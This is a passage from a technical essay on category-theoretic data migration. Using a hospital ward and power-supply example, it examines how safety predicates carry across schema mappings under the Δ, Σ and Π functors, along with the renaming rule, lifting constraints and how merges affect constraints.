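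Schultz and Wisnesky show that a query of this kind can always be written as a pair of mappings, one from the new schema and one from the old, into a third schema. Running the query amounts to applying Π along the mapping from the new schema and then Δ along the mapping from the old. An earlier design, in Spivak and Wisnesky's *Relational Foundations For Functorial Data Migration* (2015), used three mappings and applied Δ, then Π, then Σ. It restricted the last mapping so that Σ could unite rows without merging them, and it guaranteed that any two queries run in a row could be combined into one, so several revisions could collapse into one step. In practice, Schultz and Wisnesky found this design hard to program in, because users had to write out whole mappings and Π took a lot of computation.

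### Where the predicate lives

The simplest option is to keep the predicate outside the schema, as a logical sentence about its instances. All three data migration functors then remain available, and the schema can still describe unsafe states. However, the definition of a schema mapping doesn't refer to this sentence, so a mapping can be valid even when the predicate is translated badly.

Equations inside the schema do constrain the mapping, because each one must still hold after translation. In his 2010 paper, Spivak lists this check among the main advantages of declaring path equations. To gain this check without ruling out unsafe states, give the old Ward table a true-or-false column, adequate, with the equation

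w.adequate = atLeast(w.fedBy.rating, 5)

A ward with a supply rated 3 has "false" in the `adequate` column, and the predicate becomes "`adequate` is true for every ward". A mapping must send `adequate` to something in the new schema that satisfies the translated equation. All three data migration functors still exist, since the predicate is an ordinary schema equation.

Such equations concern one row at a time, so they can't express "no two wards share a backup", which compares two. Spivak covers rules like this with lifting constraints, which require every occurrence of one pattern of rows to extend to a larger pattern. They can also require that every backup serves some ward. Sketches, the older and richer kind of schema, can express some conditions that lifting constraints can't, such as one set of rows being the complement of another.

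According to Spivak, only the migration functor Δ remains available with sketches, while Spivak and Wisnesky say that some or all of the three functors (Δ, Σ and Π) may be lost. Two small examples show how this happens.

As an example of Π, suppose the old and new schemas both have the tables Ward and Backup and the column backupFeed, and the new schema adds the rule that no two wards share a backup. In the old state, two wards share one backup. We can use the correspondence that defines Π to count the rows of the result from homomorphisms out of a small new state J.

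- If J is one backup and no wards, there is one homomorphism to the old state, so the result has one backup.
- If J is one ward with its backup, there are two, so the result has two wards.

Two wards with one backup break the rule, so Π doesn't exist. Σ does exist here, but it merges the two wards into one.

For Σ, suppose both schemas have a Supply table, plus Mains and Backup tables whose rows each point to a supply. The new schema adds the rule that every supply is either a mains unit or a backup, and never both. The old state has a single supply of unrecorded kind. Σ would have to make this supply one or the other, and the result would need a homomorphism to every new state that could receive the supply. If Σ made it a mains unit, there would be no homomorphism to a hospital whose only supply is a backup, and the same problem arises with the two kinds swapped. So Σ doesn't exist either,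 because the rule forces a decision that the data don't support.

A third option is to put the predicate in the schema as a relation. In the schemas used so far, every column is a function, so each ward has exactly one supply. *Data Operations are Functorial Semantics* (Lambert, 2022) describes two alternatives. The first, from earlier work by Evan Patterson, is relational ologs, which use relations in place of functions (an olog, or ontology log, is a diagram of concepts and the links between them). The second, Lambert's own proposal, uses double categories, which have one kind of arrow for functions and another for relations.

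He explains the need for relations with characters from the television series *Stargate*, in which each System Lord has a chief warrior called a First Prime. A function would require every lord to have exactly one First Prime at all times, but a lord may be between First Primes, or the data may list all the First Primes a lord has ever had. In the hospital, a relation would allow a ward to have no supply, or two. "Adequately supplied" could also be a relation that holds for some wards and not others. Lambert's framework also has an operation called the tabulator, which turns a proposition into a table of the things for which it is true.

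However, this approach is less developed for moving data between schemas. Lambert wrote in 2022 that the relational counterpart of the migration functors "isn't clear". His own framework selects, filters and joins data within one schema, without a mapping, and he left the counterpart of Σ for later work. Schultz and Wisnesky note that, for finite databases, Patterson's relational ologs are equivalent to their own schemas extended with a standard class of non-equational rules, so the risk to Π applies to relational ologs too.

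### Six valid mappings

Wherever the predicate is, the functor laws don't ensure that the mapping means the right thing. The hospital example is small enough to list all six mappings from the old schema to the new one that use only plain columns, with no typeside operations or constants. The last two columns of the table show what Δ puts in the old tables under each mapping, for the hospital with wards w1 and w2.

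| | Ward goes to | Supply goes to | fedBy goes to | rating goes to | Rows of old Ward | Rows of old Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ward | Mains | mainFeed | rating of Mains | w1, w2 | m1 |
| 2 | Ward | Backup | backupFeed | rating of Backup | w1, w2 | b1, b2 |
| 3 | Ward | Ward | path of length zero | mainFeed, then rating | w1, w2 | w1, w2 |
| 4 | Ward | Ward | path of length zero | backupFeed, then rating | w1, w2 | w1, w2 |
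| 5 | Mains | Mains | path of length zero | rating of Mains | m1 | m1 |
| 6 | Backup | Backup | path of length zero | rating of Backup | b1, b2 | b1, b2 |

The list is complete because Supply can only go to Mains, Backup or Ward. If Supply goes to Mains, Ward must go to a table with a path to Mains, which means Ward or Mains itself. By the same argument, two mappings send Supply to Backup. If Supply goes to Ward, Ward must go to Ward too, but rating can follow either feed, which gives the last two mappings.

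Only mappings 1 and 2 send wards to wards and supplies to units. The hospital passes the old predicate under mapping 1 and fails it under mapping 2. Mapping 3 treats each ward as its own supply, but always gives this predicate the same truth value as mapping 1. Mappings 1 and 3 can differ on another predicate, such as "every supply is rated at least 5". A weak mains unit that feeds no ward would make it false under mapping 1, but would not appear under mapping 3. Testing one predicate can therefore miss a wrong mapping.

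Spivak remarks that there are generally many functors between two categories, and far fewer that roughly respect the labels. Here, matching labels rules out mappings 5 and 6, which rename Ward, but it doesn't decide among the other four because no new table is called Supply. With typeside operations, the list becomes infinite, since rating could also go to plus(rating, 1), plus(rating, 2) and so on. The engineers may also want a mapping that isn't among the six, such as one that sends Supply to Ward and rating to the smaller of the ward's two ratings.

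### On what basis?

Durusau (2014), in *Metaphor*, a short blog post about a web tool for functorial data migration, didn't doubt that category theory could create mappings between schemas, but he couldn't see the basis for them. If one schema has only a firstName element and the other only givenName, anyone can map one to the other, but he asked which properties of the two had to match to justify it. Without knowing that, he asked, how can one person be sure that their mappings agree with someone else's?

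The six mappings support the first part of the objection, because all six satisfy the laws. Other methods don't supply a basis for choosing a mapping either. Spivak and Wisnesky describe Clio, an earlier tool for relational databases in which users draw lines between the related elements of two schemas. Schultz and Wisnesky's method for combining two databases requires the user to provide an overlap, for example that Patient and Person are the same table and that Pete and Peter are the same person.

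A mapping is an explicit list, so two engineers can compare theirs line by line. Spivak and Wisnesky count two mappings as equivalent when the functors are naturally isomorphic, which means, roughly, that they differ only by swapping tables that the schema already makes interchangeable. The new hospital schema has no interchangeable tables, so no two of the six mappings are equivalent, and a comparison would show any disagreement between the engineers.

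Rules make the comparison sharper. Add the adequate column to the old Ward table as above, and suppose the new team has its own adequate column, with this equation:

w.adequate = atLeast(w.backupFeed.rating, 5)

If we still use only plain columns, mappings 5 and 6 now fail because Mains and Backup have no true-or-false column to receive adequate. Mappings 1 and 3 fail because they turn the old equation into one about the mains rating that doesn't follow from the new schema. The remaining mappings, 2 and 4, both read the backup rating. An engineer who had assumed that "supply" meant mains would discover the mistake when the check failed, before any data moved.

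But this works only because someone on the new team had already decided that adequacy depends on the backup. The check compares two human decisions and can't show that either is right. Schultz and Wisnesky also point out that checking a mapping amounts to proving equations, which is only semi-decidable in general. A search will eventually confirm a valid mapping but may run forever on an invalid one, though this isn't a concern for schemas as small as the hospital's.

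The check has nothing to compare where the schemas have no rules. For example, if Durusau's second schema also had a familyName column, a mapping from firstName to familyName would pass the check.

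## Translating a predicate when the old terms can be defined in the new ones

A mapping from the old model to the new one defines every old table and column in new terms, so an old condition can be translated by substituting these definitions. For a large class of conditions, a theorem guarantees that testing the translated condition on a new state gives the same answer as converting the state to the old form with Δ and testing the original condition there. Choosing the mapping still requires human judgement.

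### The renaming rule

Let F be a mapping from the old schema S to the new schema T, and let J be an instance on T. The class of conditions is the first-order sentences. These start from equations between expressions, such as atLeast(w.fedBy.rating, 5) = true, and combine them with "and", "or", "not", "if … then", "for every row of this table" and "there is a row of this table". Given an old sentence φ, write F(φ) for the sentence that results from replacing each table and column in φ with its image under F. The renaming rule is then:

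Δ(J) satisfies φ if and only if J satisfies F(φ).

The proof goes through the parts of a sentence from the smallest up.

1. Rows. By the formula for Δ, the old table s in Δ(J) has the same rows as the new table F(s) in J. A variable that ranges over s on one side therefore has the same possible values as a variable that ranges over F(s) on the other.
2. Expressions. If x is the same row on both sides, then x.c in Δ(J) has the value that J gives to F(c) at x, because that is how Δ fills old columns. Constants and operations such as atLeast are the same on both sides, since a mapping leaves the typeside alone. So every expression has the same value as its translation.
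3. Equations. Both sides compare the same two values.
4. "And", "or", "not", "if … then". The truth of the whole depends only on the truth of the parts.
5. Quantifiers. "For every row of s" and "for every row of F(s)" run through the same rows, and for each row the rest of the sentence has the same truth value on both sides. The same goes for "there is".

The proof doesn't limit how many rows a sentence can compare, so the rule covers conditions that a schema equation can't express. For example, in the hospital with separate mains and backup units, the old predicate might have been "if two different wards share a supply, that supply is rated at least 60". The variables v and w stand for any two rows of Ward.

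| Supply goes to | Renamed predicate | Result for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mains | If v.mainFeed = w.mainFeed and v ≠ w, then atLeast(v.mainFeed.rating, 60) | Fails, because w1 and w2 share m1, rated 50 |
| Backup | If v.backupFeed = w.backupFeed and v ≠ w, then atLeast(v.backupFeed.rating, 60) | Holds, because w1 and w2 have different backups |
| Ward, with each ward as its own supply | If v = w and v ≠ w, then atLeast(v.mainFeed.rating, 60) | Holds in every possible state |

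All three mappings are valid and the rule is true of all three, but the last one turns the predicate into a condition that nothing can break. An engineer who saw only the result "holds" would miss this. They would probably notice it if they read the renamed sentence, so it is worth printing the sentence for someone to read.

Because of this rule, a monitor can test F(φ) directly on new states without computing Δ. Old proofs also remain usable. Suppose the engineers have proved that every old state that satisfies A also satisfies B, and let J be a new state that satisfies F(A). Then Δ(J) satisfies A and therefore B, so J satisfies F(B). The engineers still need to check F(A) against the new hospital, but they don't have to repeat the proof that A implies B.

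However, F(φ) mentions only the tables and columns that F reaches. If the new model also has a table of ambulances that F doesn't reach, a translated predicate has the same truth value in any two states that differ only in their ambulances, so a hazard that involves ambulances needs a new predicate. Sums over a whole table, such as the total rating of all supplies, are not first-order and need other methods.

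Schultz and Wisnesky point out that Δ preserves an instance's data values and labelled nulls, so unknown values also carry over unchanged. If r is a null, atLeast(r, 5) equals neither true nor false, so "every rating gives true" fails while "no rating gives false" holds. The two sentences agree on complete data, and renaming preserves their difference on missing data. It is safer to write the predicate in the first form before translating it, so that an unknown rating makes it fail.

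### The satisfaction condition

Logicians call the renaming rule the satisfaction condition of institution theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory* traces to work by Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall in 1984. *Institutions* was a response to what Goguen and Burstall called a "population explosion" among the logical systems used in computer science. They wanted results that would hold for all of these systems. An institution consists of the following parts.

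| Part of an institution | For databases |
|---|---|
| Signatures (vocabularies) and maps between them | Schemas and schema mappings |
| Sentences, which translate forward along a map | Predicates, renamed by F |
| Models, which translate backward along a map | Instances, read through Δ |
| A relation of satisfaction between models and sentences | An instance meets or fails a predicate |

The main requirement is that satisfaction doesn't change when the notation does. *Algebraic Model Management* (Schultz, Spivak and Wisnesky, 2016) identifies Δ with the "model reduct functor" of institution theory, which translates models backward. Every institution has one, and according to Schultz and Wisnesky, this is why Alagić and Bernstein, who had earlier used institutions to study data integration, worked mainly with Δ. Σ and Π need not exist in an arbitrary institution.

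Published proofs of the condition mostly cover a slightly simpler case. *Non-determinsitic algebraic rewriting as adjunction* (2022) gives it as the Satisfaction Lemma for many-sorted algebra, the logic of several kinds of things with functions between them. In that setting, a map sends each function symbol to another function symbol. A CQL mapping may instead send a column to an expression, which makes it a derived signature morphism, and Schultz, Spivak and Wisnesky found that many practical mappings need this. The second step of the proof above also covers this case, because it uses only the value of F(c), not its form.

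### Splitting a column

Suppose the hospital still has one supply per ward, but the engineers find a single rating too crude because a generator can deliver more power for a few seconds than it can for hours. They replace the rating column of Supply with two columns, continuous and peak.

No new column is called rating, but the old term can still be defined. One cautious definition sends rating to min(continuous, peak). The renamed predicate is

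for every row w of Ward, atLeast(min(w.fedBy.continuous, w.fedBy.peak), 5) = true.

A supply with a continuous rating of 4 and a peak of 9 fails, because min(4, 9) = 4. It would have passed if the mapping had sent rating to peak. Here are three supplies under three mappings. Someone typed the last supply's figures into the wrong columns.

| Continuous | Peak | rating = min of both | rating = continuous | rating = peak |
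|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 6 | 9 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 9 | 4 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The minimum is at least 5 exactly when both numbers are, so this mapping is the strictest of the three for this predicate. For an upper limit, the cautious choice is the maximum. Suppose the old model also required every supply to be rated at most 60, because the wiring can't carry more. A generator with a continuous rating of 50 and a peak of 70 has a minimum of 50 and passes, though it can overload the wiring. A single mapping gives "rating" a single meaning, so if the old model used the word for two purposes, the engineers need two mappings, one for each predicate. The renaming rule then applies to each separately.

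If the new schema includes the equation min(s.continuous, s.peak) = s.continuous for every supply s, then mapping rating to the minimum and mapping it to continuous are the same mapping, because the two expressions are provably equal. However, the new model can then no longer represent the third supply in the table, whose figures break the equation.

These mappings also depend on the typeside. The old model never used min, but the two schemas must share one typeside, so the engineers have to add min to it before they can write the mapping. They must also supply its equations, because without them min(4, 9) would have no known value, and a predicate about it would be as undecided as one about a null. *Algebraic Databases* uses the same technique for a table with columns for length and width. If the typeside has multiplication, area can be defined from the two columns.

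### Lifting constraints

The renaming rule works because Δ copies rows one for one. Π builds rows out of combinations, so no single new table has rows that can stand in for the old ones, and renaming doesn't apply. Lifting constraints, a different form of predicate, can be translated through both Δ and Π.

To define lifting constraints, Spivak first turns a state into a category that has an object for each row and an arrow for each cell, together with a functor that sends each row to its table. A lifting constraint on a schema S is a pair of functors, m from W to R and n from R to S. W is the pattern that triggers the constraint, and R is the pattern it requires. m maps W into R, possibly collapsing parts of W, and n labels R with tables and columns of S. A state satisfies the constraint if every correctly labeled copy of W in it extends to a correctly labeled copy of R.

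Two of Spivak's examples show the range.

| Constraint | W | R | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table T is not empty | Nothing | One row of T | The empty pattern occurs once in any state, so there must be a row of T to extend it |
| Column f is injective | Two rows whose f cells point to the same row | One row with its f cell | The two rows both map to the single row of R, so they must have been the same row |

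In the hospital, the second constraint holds for backupFeed. It fails for mainFeed, because w1 and w2 both point to m1 and no single ward can be both. The first constraint, that Ward is not empty, is useful alongside any safety predicate that begins "for every ward", because a migration that loses every ward would satisfy the predicate but break the constraint.

Schultz, Spivak and Wisnesky note that database theorists already use these constraints under the name "embedded dependencies". Embedded dependencies can't express some rules, such as Spivak's example that one table is the union of two others. A first-order sentence can express that rule because it needs only an "or", so the renaming rule remains the more general tool under Δ.

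### Queries read through Δ

Spivak also treats a query as a lifting problem. The query fixes a copy of W, made of the known rows, and its results are all the ways to extend that copy to R. A lifting constraint then requires that the query always have at least one result.

The earlier result about Δ steps is his Proposition 5.3.3, which shows that an old query has the same results on Δ(J) as its translation has on the new state J. The translated query keeps W and R and replaces the label n with n followed by F. The proof uses the category of rows, whose objects for Δ(J) each consist of an old table s and a row of F(s) in J. So a copy of R in Δ(J) with labels n is the same as a copy of R in J with labels n followed by F, and the results match one to one.

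Spivak states this for queries, but the version for constraints follows directly. Copies of W in the two states match in the same way as copies of R, so every copy of W extends to a copy of R in Δ(J) exactly when every copy does in J. We therefore only have to relabel a lifting constraint to translate it through Δ. For example, a pattern with two wards and a supply still has two wards and a supply after translation.

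### Moving a constraint across an adjunction

For Π, it helps to turn each pattern into a small state. The pattern "one ward" becomes the state generated by a single ward w, which also has a supply w.fedBy and an unknown rating. Schultz and Wisnesky call this a frozen instance, a term from database theory. Spivak notes that, in general, copies of a pattern in a state correspond to homomorphisms from the frozen pattern to that state. A constraint becomes a homomorphism m from a state P to a state Q. A state I satisfies m if every homomorphism from P to I extends along m to one from Q to I.

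With a typeside, the hospital's own predicate has this form. Let P be the frozen pattern "one ward w", and let Q be P plus the fact atLeast(w.fedBy.rating, 5) = true. A homomorphism from P to I picks a ward of I, and it extends to Q exactly when that ward's supply is rated at least 5.

The rules for the three functors are as follows.

| State to test | Satisfies m exactly when |
|---|---|
| Δ(J) | J satisfies Σ(m) |
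| Π(I) | I satisfies Δ(m) |
| Σ(I) | No rule in general |

The first two rules follow from the correspondences between homomorphisms that define Σ and Π. Each homomorphism from P to Δ(J) corresponds to exactly one homomorphism from Σ(P) to J, and vice versa. This correspondence respects composition, so if g from Σ(Q) to J corresponds to g′ from Q to Δ(J), then Σ(m) followed by g corresponds to m followed by g′. A homomorphism from P to Δ(J) therefore extends along m exactly when the corresponding homomorphism from Σ(P) to J extends along Σ(m), so all of them extend on one side if and only if all of them extend on the other. The second rule has the same proof, with Δ and Π in place of Σ and Δ.

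The first rule gives the same answer as relabelling. The second goes beyond Spivak's results, since he says that his description of Π in terms of queries doesn't relate queries on a database to queries on the result of applying Π to it. This rule is useful when the mapping runs from the new schema to the old one, so that Π converts new states to old ones.

Take the mapping that tries to undo the split by sending both Mains and Backup to Supply. For the hospital, Π returned no wards at all, and the result passed the old predicate. Applying Δ to the frozen pattern "one ward" copies its supply into both Mains and Backup, with the same unknown rating in each. A homomorphism from this state to the hospital picks a ward whose mains unit and backup have the same rating. So the old predicate, translated, reads:

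every ward whose mains and backup have the same rating has a rating of at least 5.

The hospital satisfies this because it has no such ward. Translating the constraint that Ward is not empty gives "some ward has a mains and a backup with the same rating", which the hospital fails. An engineer can do both translations before computing Π, and would see from either one that this mapping is useless for the purpose.

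### Patterns that become infinite

Translation can turn a small pattern into an infinite one. When the new schema adds the column upstream to Supply, as in the earlier example, Σ turns the frozen pattern "one supply s" into an infinite chain. Under the first rule this is not a problem, because a homomorphism from the chain is determined by where it sends s, so we still test one supply at a time.

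The problem is more serious under the second rule. If the new constraint is "every supply is its own upstream", then P is the endless chain and Q is a single supply that points to itself. Δ drops the upstream column, which leaves P as infinitely many unlinked supplies and Q as one supply. The translated constraint on the old state is that any infinite list of supplies, repeats allowed, has the same supply in every place. A computer can't check this by going through the lists. The constraint is equivalent to "there is at most one supply", which is easy to check, but the rule doesn't produce that version. Schultz and Wisnesky had the same problem composing queries. Their general definition can give a query with infinitely many variables even when an equivalent finite query exists, so their tool instead unfolds one query into the other.

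### Why Σ has no such rule

To translate constraints through Σ by the same argument, we would need Σ to have a left adjoint, just as Δ has Σ. In general it doesn't have one. A functor with a left adjoint preserves limits, and Schultz, Spivak and Wisnesky list only Δ and Π as preserving them. Σ can fail to do so even in a small case. Suppose there are no data columns and the old schema has two tables, Mains and Backup, both sent to a new table Supply. The state with one row in each old table is a limit, so a functor that preserves limits would send it to the state with one row in Supply, but Σ sends it to the state with two.

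The new constraint "Supply is not empty" can't be translated into lifting constraints on the old schema. Σ(I) satisfies it when I has a mains unit or a backup. If two states satisfy a lifting constraint, so does their product, the state whose rows are pairs with one row from each. (A copy of W in the product gives a copy in each state, both copies extend, and the extensions pair up.) Suppose one old state has a single mains unit and no backups, and another has a single backup and no mains units. Σ of either has one supply, but their product has no rows in either table, so Σ of the product is empty. Any set of lifting constraints that both states satisfy is therefore also satisfied by their product, which the translation should exclude.

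A first-order sentence works here because it can express "there is a mains unit or there is a backup". But first-order logic isn't always enough either. Suppose the old schema has wards, supplies, and cables that each join two supplies, while the new schema has only wards and grids. The mapping sends both Supply and Cable to Grid, and the two ends of a cable to the path of length zero. Σ then merges all the supplies that cables join into one grid. The new constraint "there is at most one grid" holds exactly when every supply can be reached from every other along cables. No first-order sentence can express this, which is a standard result in logic.

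For every Σ, query results carry over to the new state, though a merge may add more (Spivak's Proposition 5.3.2, mentioned earlier). Suppose ward w1 draws on supply s1, ward w2 draws on supply s2, and a cable connects the supplies. In the old state, a query for the wards on the same supply as w1 returns only w1. After Σ merges the supplies, the same query returns both wards. A requirement that some pattern exists therefore survives the migration, but a ban on a pattern may not. Here, "no two wards share a supply" is true before the migration and false after it. Bans are more likely to survive when Σ only takes unions of rows and never merges them.

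## Carrying a predicate when one table is split into several

The renaming rule requires a definition of every old term in the new model, and a split can leave an old term without one. The mapping can instead run from the new schema to the old, sending both Mains and Backup to Supply. Σ or Π then converts the new data to the old form. Σ and Π suit different kinds of split, and the hospital's split combines both kinds.

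### Kinds and parts

When a table is split by kind, each old row corresponds to one row in one of the new tables. In Fong and Spivak's airline example, the tables Economy and First Class both map to Airline Seat. Every seat belongs to one class, so Σ combines the two tables into the full list of seats.

When a table is split into parts, each old row corresponds to a row in every new table. Suppose the old Supply table had two columns, rating and delay (the number of seconds a supply takes to start), and engineers replace it with a Generator table that has the rating and a Switch table that has the delay. An old supply is now a generator together with a switch, which suggests using Π, because Π builds rows from combinations of existing rows.

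Counting rows quickly distinguishes a split into kinds from a split into parts. Ten supplies in the old table become ten rows in total across the new tables if the split is into kinds, and ten rows in each new table if it is into parts.

Π also requires a column between Generator and Switch that records which parts belong together. If that column works like ageRow in the earlier example, Π returns the correct ten pairs; without it, Π returns all hundred. Δ returns the same ten along the mapping from the old schema to the new one that sends Supply to Generator, and delay to the path from a generator through its switch to the delay. So when one of the new tables points to all the others, the old term does have a definition, and the renaming rule applies.

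The hospital's units split into two kinds, mains and backup. Each ward has one of each, so a ward's supply splits into two parts. An old table of units would have three rows (m1, b1 and b2), while an old table of ward supplies would have two, one combination for each ward. The column fedBy connects wards to units, so it can't fit both readings.

### The ward example in full

Under the reversed mapping, which also sends mainFeed and backupFeed to fedBy, Σ merges all three units and Π loses both wards, as described earlier. Σ first lists the candidates for the old Supply table, which are m1, b1, b2 and two placeholders, w1.fedBy and w2.fedBy. Each feed cell in the new Ward table then makes two of these candidates equal.

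| New cell | After renaming | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| w1.mainFeed = m1 | w1.fedBy = m1 | The placeholder merges with m1 |
| w1.backupFeed = b1 | w1.fedBy = b1 | m1 = b1, so 50 = 10 |
| w2.mainFeed = m1 | w2.fedBy = m1 | The placeholder merges with m1 |
| w2.backupFeed = b2 | w2.fedBy = b2 | m1 = b2, so 50 = 3 |

Four merges reduce the five candidates to a single supply. The instance is inconsistent, so it implies both that every ward's supply is rated at least 5 and that no ward's supply is. A test that only checks whether the predicate follows from the data would therefore pass. If all the units were rated 50, the merges would turn three separate units into one without producing a contradiction.

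Π begins with every way to choose a ward, a mains unit and a backup, and then filters.

| Choice | Do the ward's feeds match? | Do the ratings match? |
|---|---|---|
| w1, m1, b1 | Yes | No (50 and 10) |
| w1, m1, b2 | No | No (50 and 3) |
| w2, m1, b1 | No | No (50 and 10) |
| w2, m1, b2 | Yes | No (50 and 3) |

Both rating columns map to the same old column, so the ratings have to match. No choice meets this condition, so the old Ward table is empty and the predicate passes. The Supply table is also empty, because each row would pair a mains unit with a backup of the same rating.

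Δ gives opposite answers along the two sensible mappings from the old schema to the new one. The predicate is true if the mapping sends Supply to Mains and false if it sends Supply to Backup.

An engineer might have wanted a ward to count as safe if at least one of its two feeds is rated at least 5. None of the four computations gives this fifth reading. Each row of the next table is a hospital with a single ward.

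| Mains rating | Backup rating | Δ, Supply to Mains | Δ, Supply to Backup | Σ | Π | At least one feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | Passes | Fails | Inconsistent | Passes, no wards | Passes |
| 3 | 50 | Fails | Passes | Inconsistent | Passes, no wards | Passes |
| 4 | 3 | Fails | Fails | Inconsistent | Passes, no wards | Fails |
| 4 | 4 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The third row is the worst of these errors, because Π passes a ward whose feeds are both too weak.

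Joining the two Δ results with "or" doesn't express the original condition either. Suppose one ward has mains and backup ratings of 50 and 3, and another has 3 and 50. Every ward has a good feed, meaning one rated at least 5, but "every mains feed is good" and "every backup feed is good" are both false, so joining them with "or" gives false. Joining them with "and" gives a useful but stricter predicate, that both feeds of every ward are good.

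The engineers can still get "at least one" by writing it into a mapping. They add the operation max to the typeside, send Supply to Ward and fedBy to the path of length zero, and send rating to the larger of the ward's two ratings. The renaming rule then gives the predicate they want. This mapping treats the ward's supply as a combination of parts, and by choosing max over min the engineers decide something the old sentence left open.

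### When Σ only unites tables

Σ is harmless when it unites rows without merging any or inventing new ones, which requires the mapping to be a discrete opfibration. For the hospital, this means that for any new table and any old column that starts at its image, exactly one column or path out of the new table must go to that old column. Paths that the equations make equal count as one. Spivak and Wisnesky prove that it is enough to check single columns rather than every longer path, and that Σ is then a disjoint union. Spivak divides "exactly one" into "at least one" and "at most one", and breaking each condition causes a different kind of damage.

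| New columns sent to the old column | Effect of Σ on the old column |
|---|---|
| None | Σ usually has to invent a value, a labelled null |
| One | Σ copies the cells |
| Two or more | Σ merges the rows they point to |

In the hospital example, Mains and Backup pass this test because each has one rating column. Ward fails it because mainFeed and backupFeed both map to fedBy.

Spivak's work suggests a way to picture the test. He observes that a state is itself a discrete opfibration over its schema, since every row has exactly one cell in every column. So a harmless split corresponds to a state of the old schema in which the rows are kinds. Here is an attempt to fill in the old Ward table this way:

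| Kind of ward | fedBy |
|---|---|
| Ward | Mains and Backup |

The cell would need two values, but a column is a function, so the table isn't valid. Anyone who knows the old schema can run this test on paper before moving any data. The test doesn't catch an old table that has no new version and no path leading to it from a table that has one. Σ leaves that table empty, which makes every predicate of the form "for every row of this table" vacuously true.

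### Splitting Ward as well

The repair is to give each kind of supply its own kind of ward.

| Kind of ward | fedBy |
|---|---|
| Ward on mains | Mains |
| Ward on backup | Backup |

The engineers can do this without changing the new model by adding an intermediate schema with these two ward tables, Mains and Backup. Δ copies each ward into both tables, once with its main feed and once with its backup, and Σ then unites the copies in the old schema.

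| Row of the old Ward table | fedBy | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| w1 on mains | m1 | 50 |
| w1 on backup | b1 | 10 |
| w2 on mains | m1 | 50 |
| w2 on backup | b2 | 3 |

There are no merges or nulls, and the old predicate fails because of the last row. This gives the strict reading, in which both feeds of every ward must be good enough. That is a sensible default if each row stands for a ward in one mode of operation, either normal running or a power cut. However, a hospital with two wards now has four rows in its Ward table, so it satisfies a sentence such as "at least three different wards have a supply rated at least 10".

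A migration of this form is also easy to run, because it needs only ordinary relational operations and one that generates new row identifiers. Spivak and Wisnesky (2014) summarised a proof of this in *A Functorial Query Language*. In the later, longer paper, they note that these operations are not enough for Σ in general, because relational algebra does not include merging rows or inventing nulls.

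### Rewriting by cases

When Σ only unites tables, every old first-order sentence has an exact translation, which is not true of Σ in general. Each quantifier over an old table becomes one quantifier for each kind.

| In the old sentence | In the rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| For every ward, A | For every ward on mains, A; and for every ward on backup, A |
| There is a ward such that A | There is a ward on mains such that A, or there is a ward on backup such that A |
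| w.fedBy | The one feed column that w's kind of ward has |
| x = y, for rows of the same kind | x = y |
| x = y, for rows of different kinds | False |

The united state satisfies the old sentence if and only if the state before the union satisfies the rewritten one. The proof is by induction on the structure of the sentence, as for the renaming rule. It uses the facts that every row of a united table has one kind, each old column has one counterpart for that kind, and Σ never merges two rows. Comparisons between data values, such as ratings, stay as they are because the number 50 is the same in both tables.

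The old predicate "no two different wards share a supply" has two quantifiers, each ranging over two kinds of ward, so it splits into four cases. The two mixed cases, with one ward on mains and the other on backup, are automatically true because a mains unit can't equal a backup unit. The other two cases require that no two different wards on mains share a mains unit and no two different wards on backup share a backup unit. The hospital fails the mains case because w1 and w2 share m1.

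The number of cases grows quickly. Three quantifiers over a table with four kinds give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cases. If the sentence is "no three different wards share a supply" and each kind of ward has its own kind of supply, 60 of them are trivially true and four remain. If the sentence is "the ratings of any three supplies add up to at most 200", none are trivial, and 20 remain after merging cases that differ only in the order of the supplies. A computer can generate and check all of these, but it is hard for an engineer to read 20 clauses and confirm that together they mean the same as the original sentence. For such predicates it may be better to run Σ and test the original sentence on the result.

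### What survives a merge

If the mapping isn't a discrete opfibration, some predicates still keep part of their meaning. The unit of Σ and Δ is a homomorphism from the new state to its round trip, and homomorphisms preserve some sentences. *Laconic schema mappings* (2009), a paper on relational data exchange, gives the intuition that a homomorphism from one state to another means the second contains at least as much information.

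Every Σ preserves requirements that some pattern exists. These are positive existential sentences, meaning sentences built from equations with "and", "or" and "there is", and every homomorphism preserves them because it preserves equations. *Homomorphism Problems in Graph Databases and Automatic Structures* (2025) uses the fact that a conjunctive query, which omits "or", holds in a database exactly when there is a homomorphism to that database from the query's pattern, treated as a small database.

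The paper's example also shows that these sentences can't require two variables to stand for different rows. Its pattern has four variables, and the homomorphism sends two of them to the same row. So "there are two supplies", written with two variables but no condition that they differ, is true of a hospital with only one. With that condition, the sentence does require real redundancy, but it is no longer positive.

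Most safety predicates are universal sentences, which don't have this protection. But many of them are violated exactly when a positive existential sentence holds. For example, "Every mains unit is rated at least 5" fails when there is a mains unit for which atLeast(rating, 5) = false, and that fact survives the migration. The following table compares a sentence about the new state with the same sentence, after renaming, about the result of Σ. It assumes that the result is consistent and the new state has no nulls.

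| Sentence about the new state | Can Σ turn true into false? | Can Σ turn false into true? |
|---|---|---|
| Every mains unit is rated at least 5 | Yes, if a backup is rated 3, because it joins the list of supplies | No |
| Some mains unit is rated at least 5 | No | Yes, if a backup is rated 10 and every mains unit is weaker than 5 |
| No two different wards share a mains unit | Yes, if it merges two supplies | Yes, if it merges the two wards |

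For predicates like the one in the first row, Σ can raise a false alarm but can't hide a real violation. This is the safer kind of error, and in some settings it might justify using an imperfect mapping. The second row is the opposite case, since a hospital that fails the predicate can pass after migration. The predicate in the third row has neither protection, because it depends on whether two rows are different, and a merge can make different rows the same.

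### Chains of merges

When Σ merges rows, the translation of an equation such as x = y has to describe every way x and y can become equal. In the hospital, b1 and b2 become equal although no ward uses both, because ward w1 links b1 to m1 and ward w2 links m1 to b2. Fong and Spivak describe the same process for combining two groupings of the same elements. Two elements end up in the same group if a chain of steps connects them, with each step staying inside a group from one of the two groupings.

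So "these two units are the same supply" becomes "a chain of wards connects these two units". No first-order sentence can express that such a chain exists, as with the supplies joined by cables.

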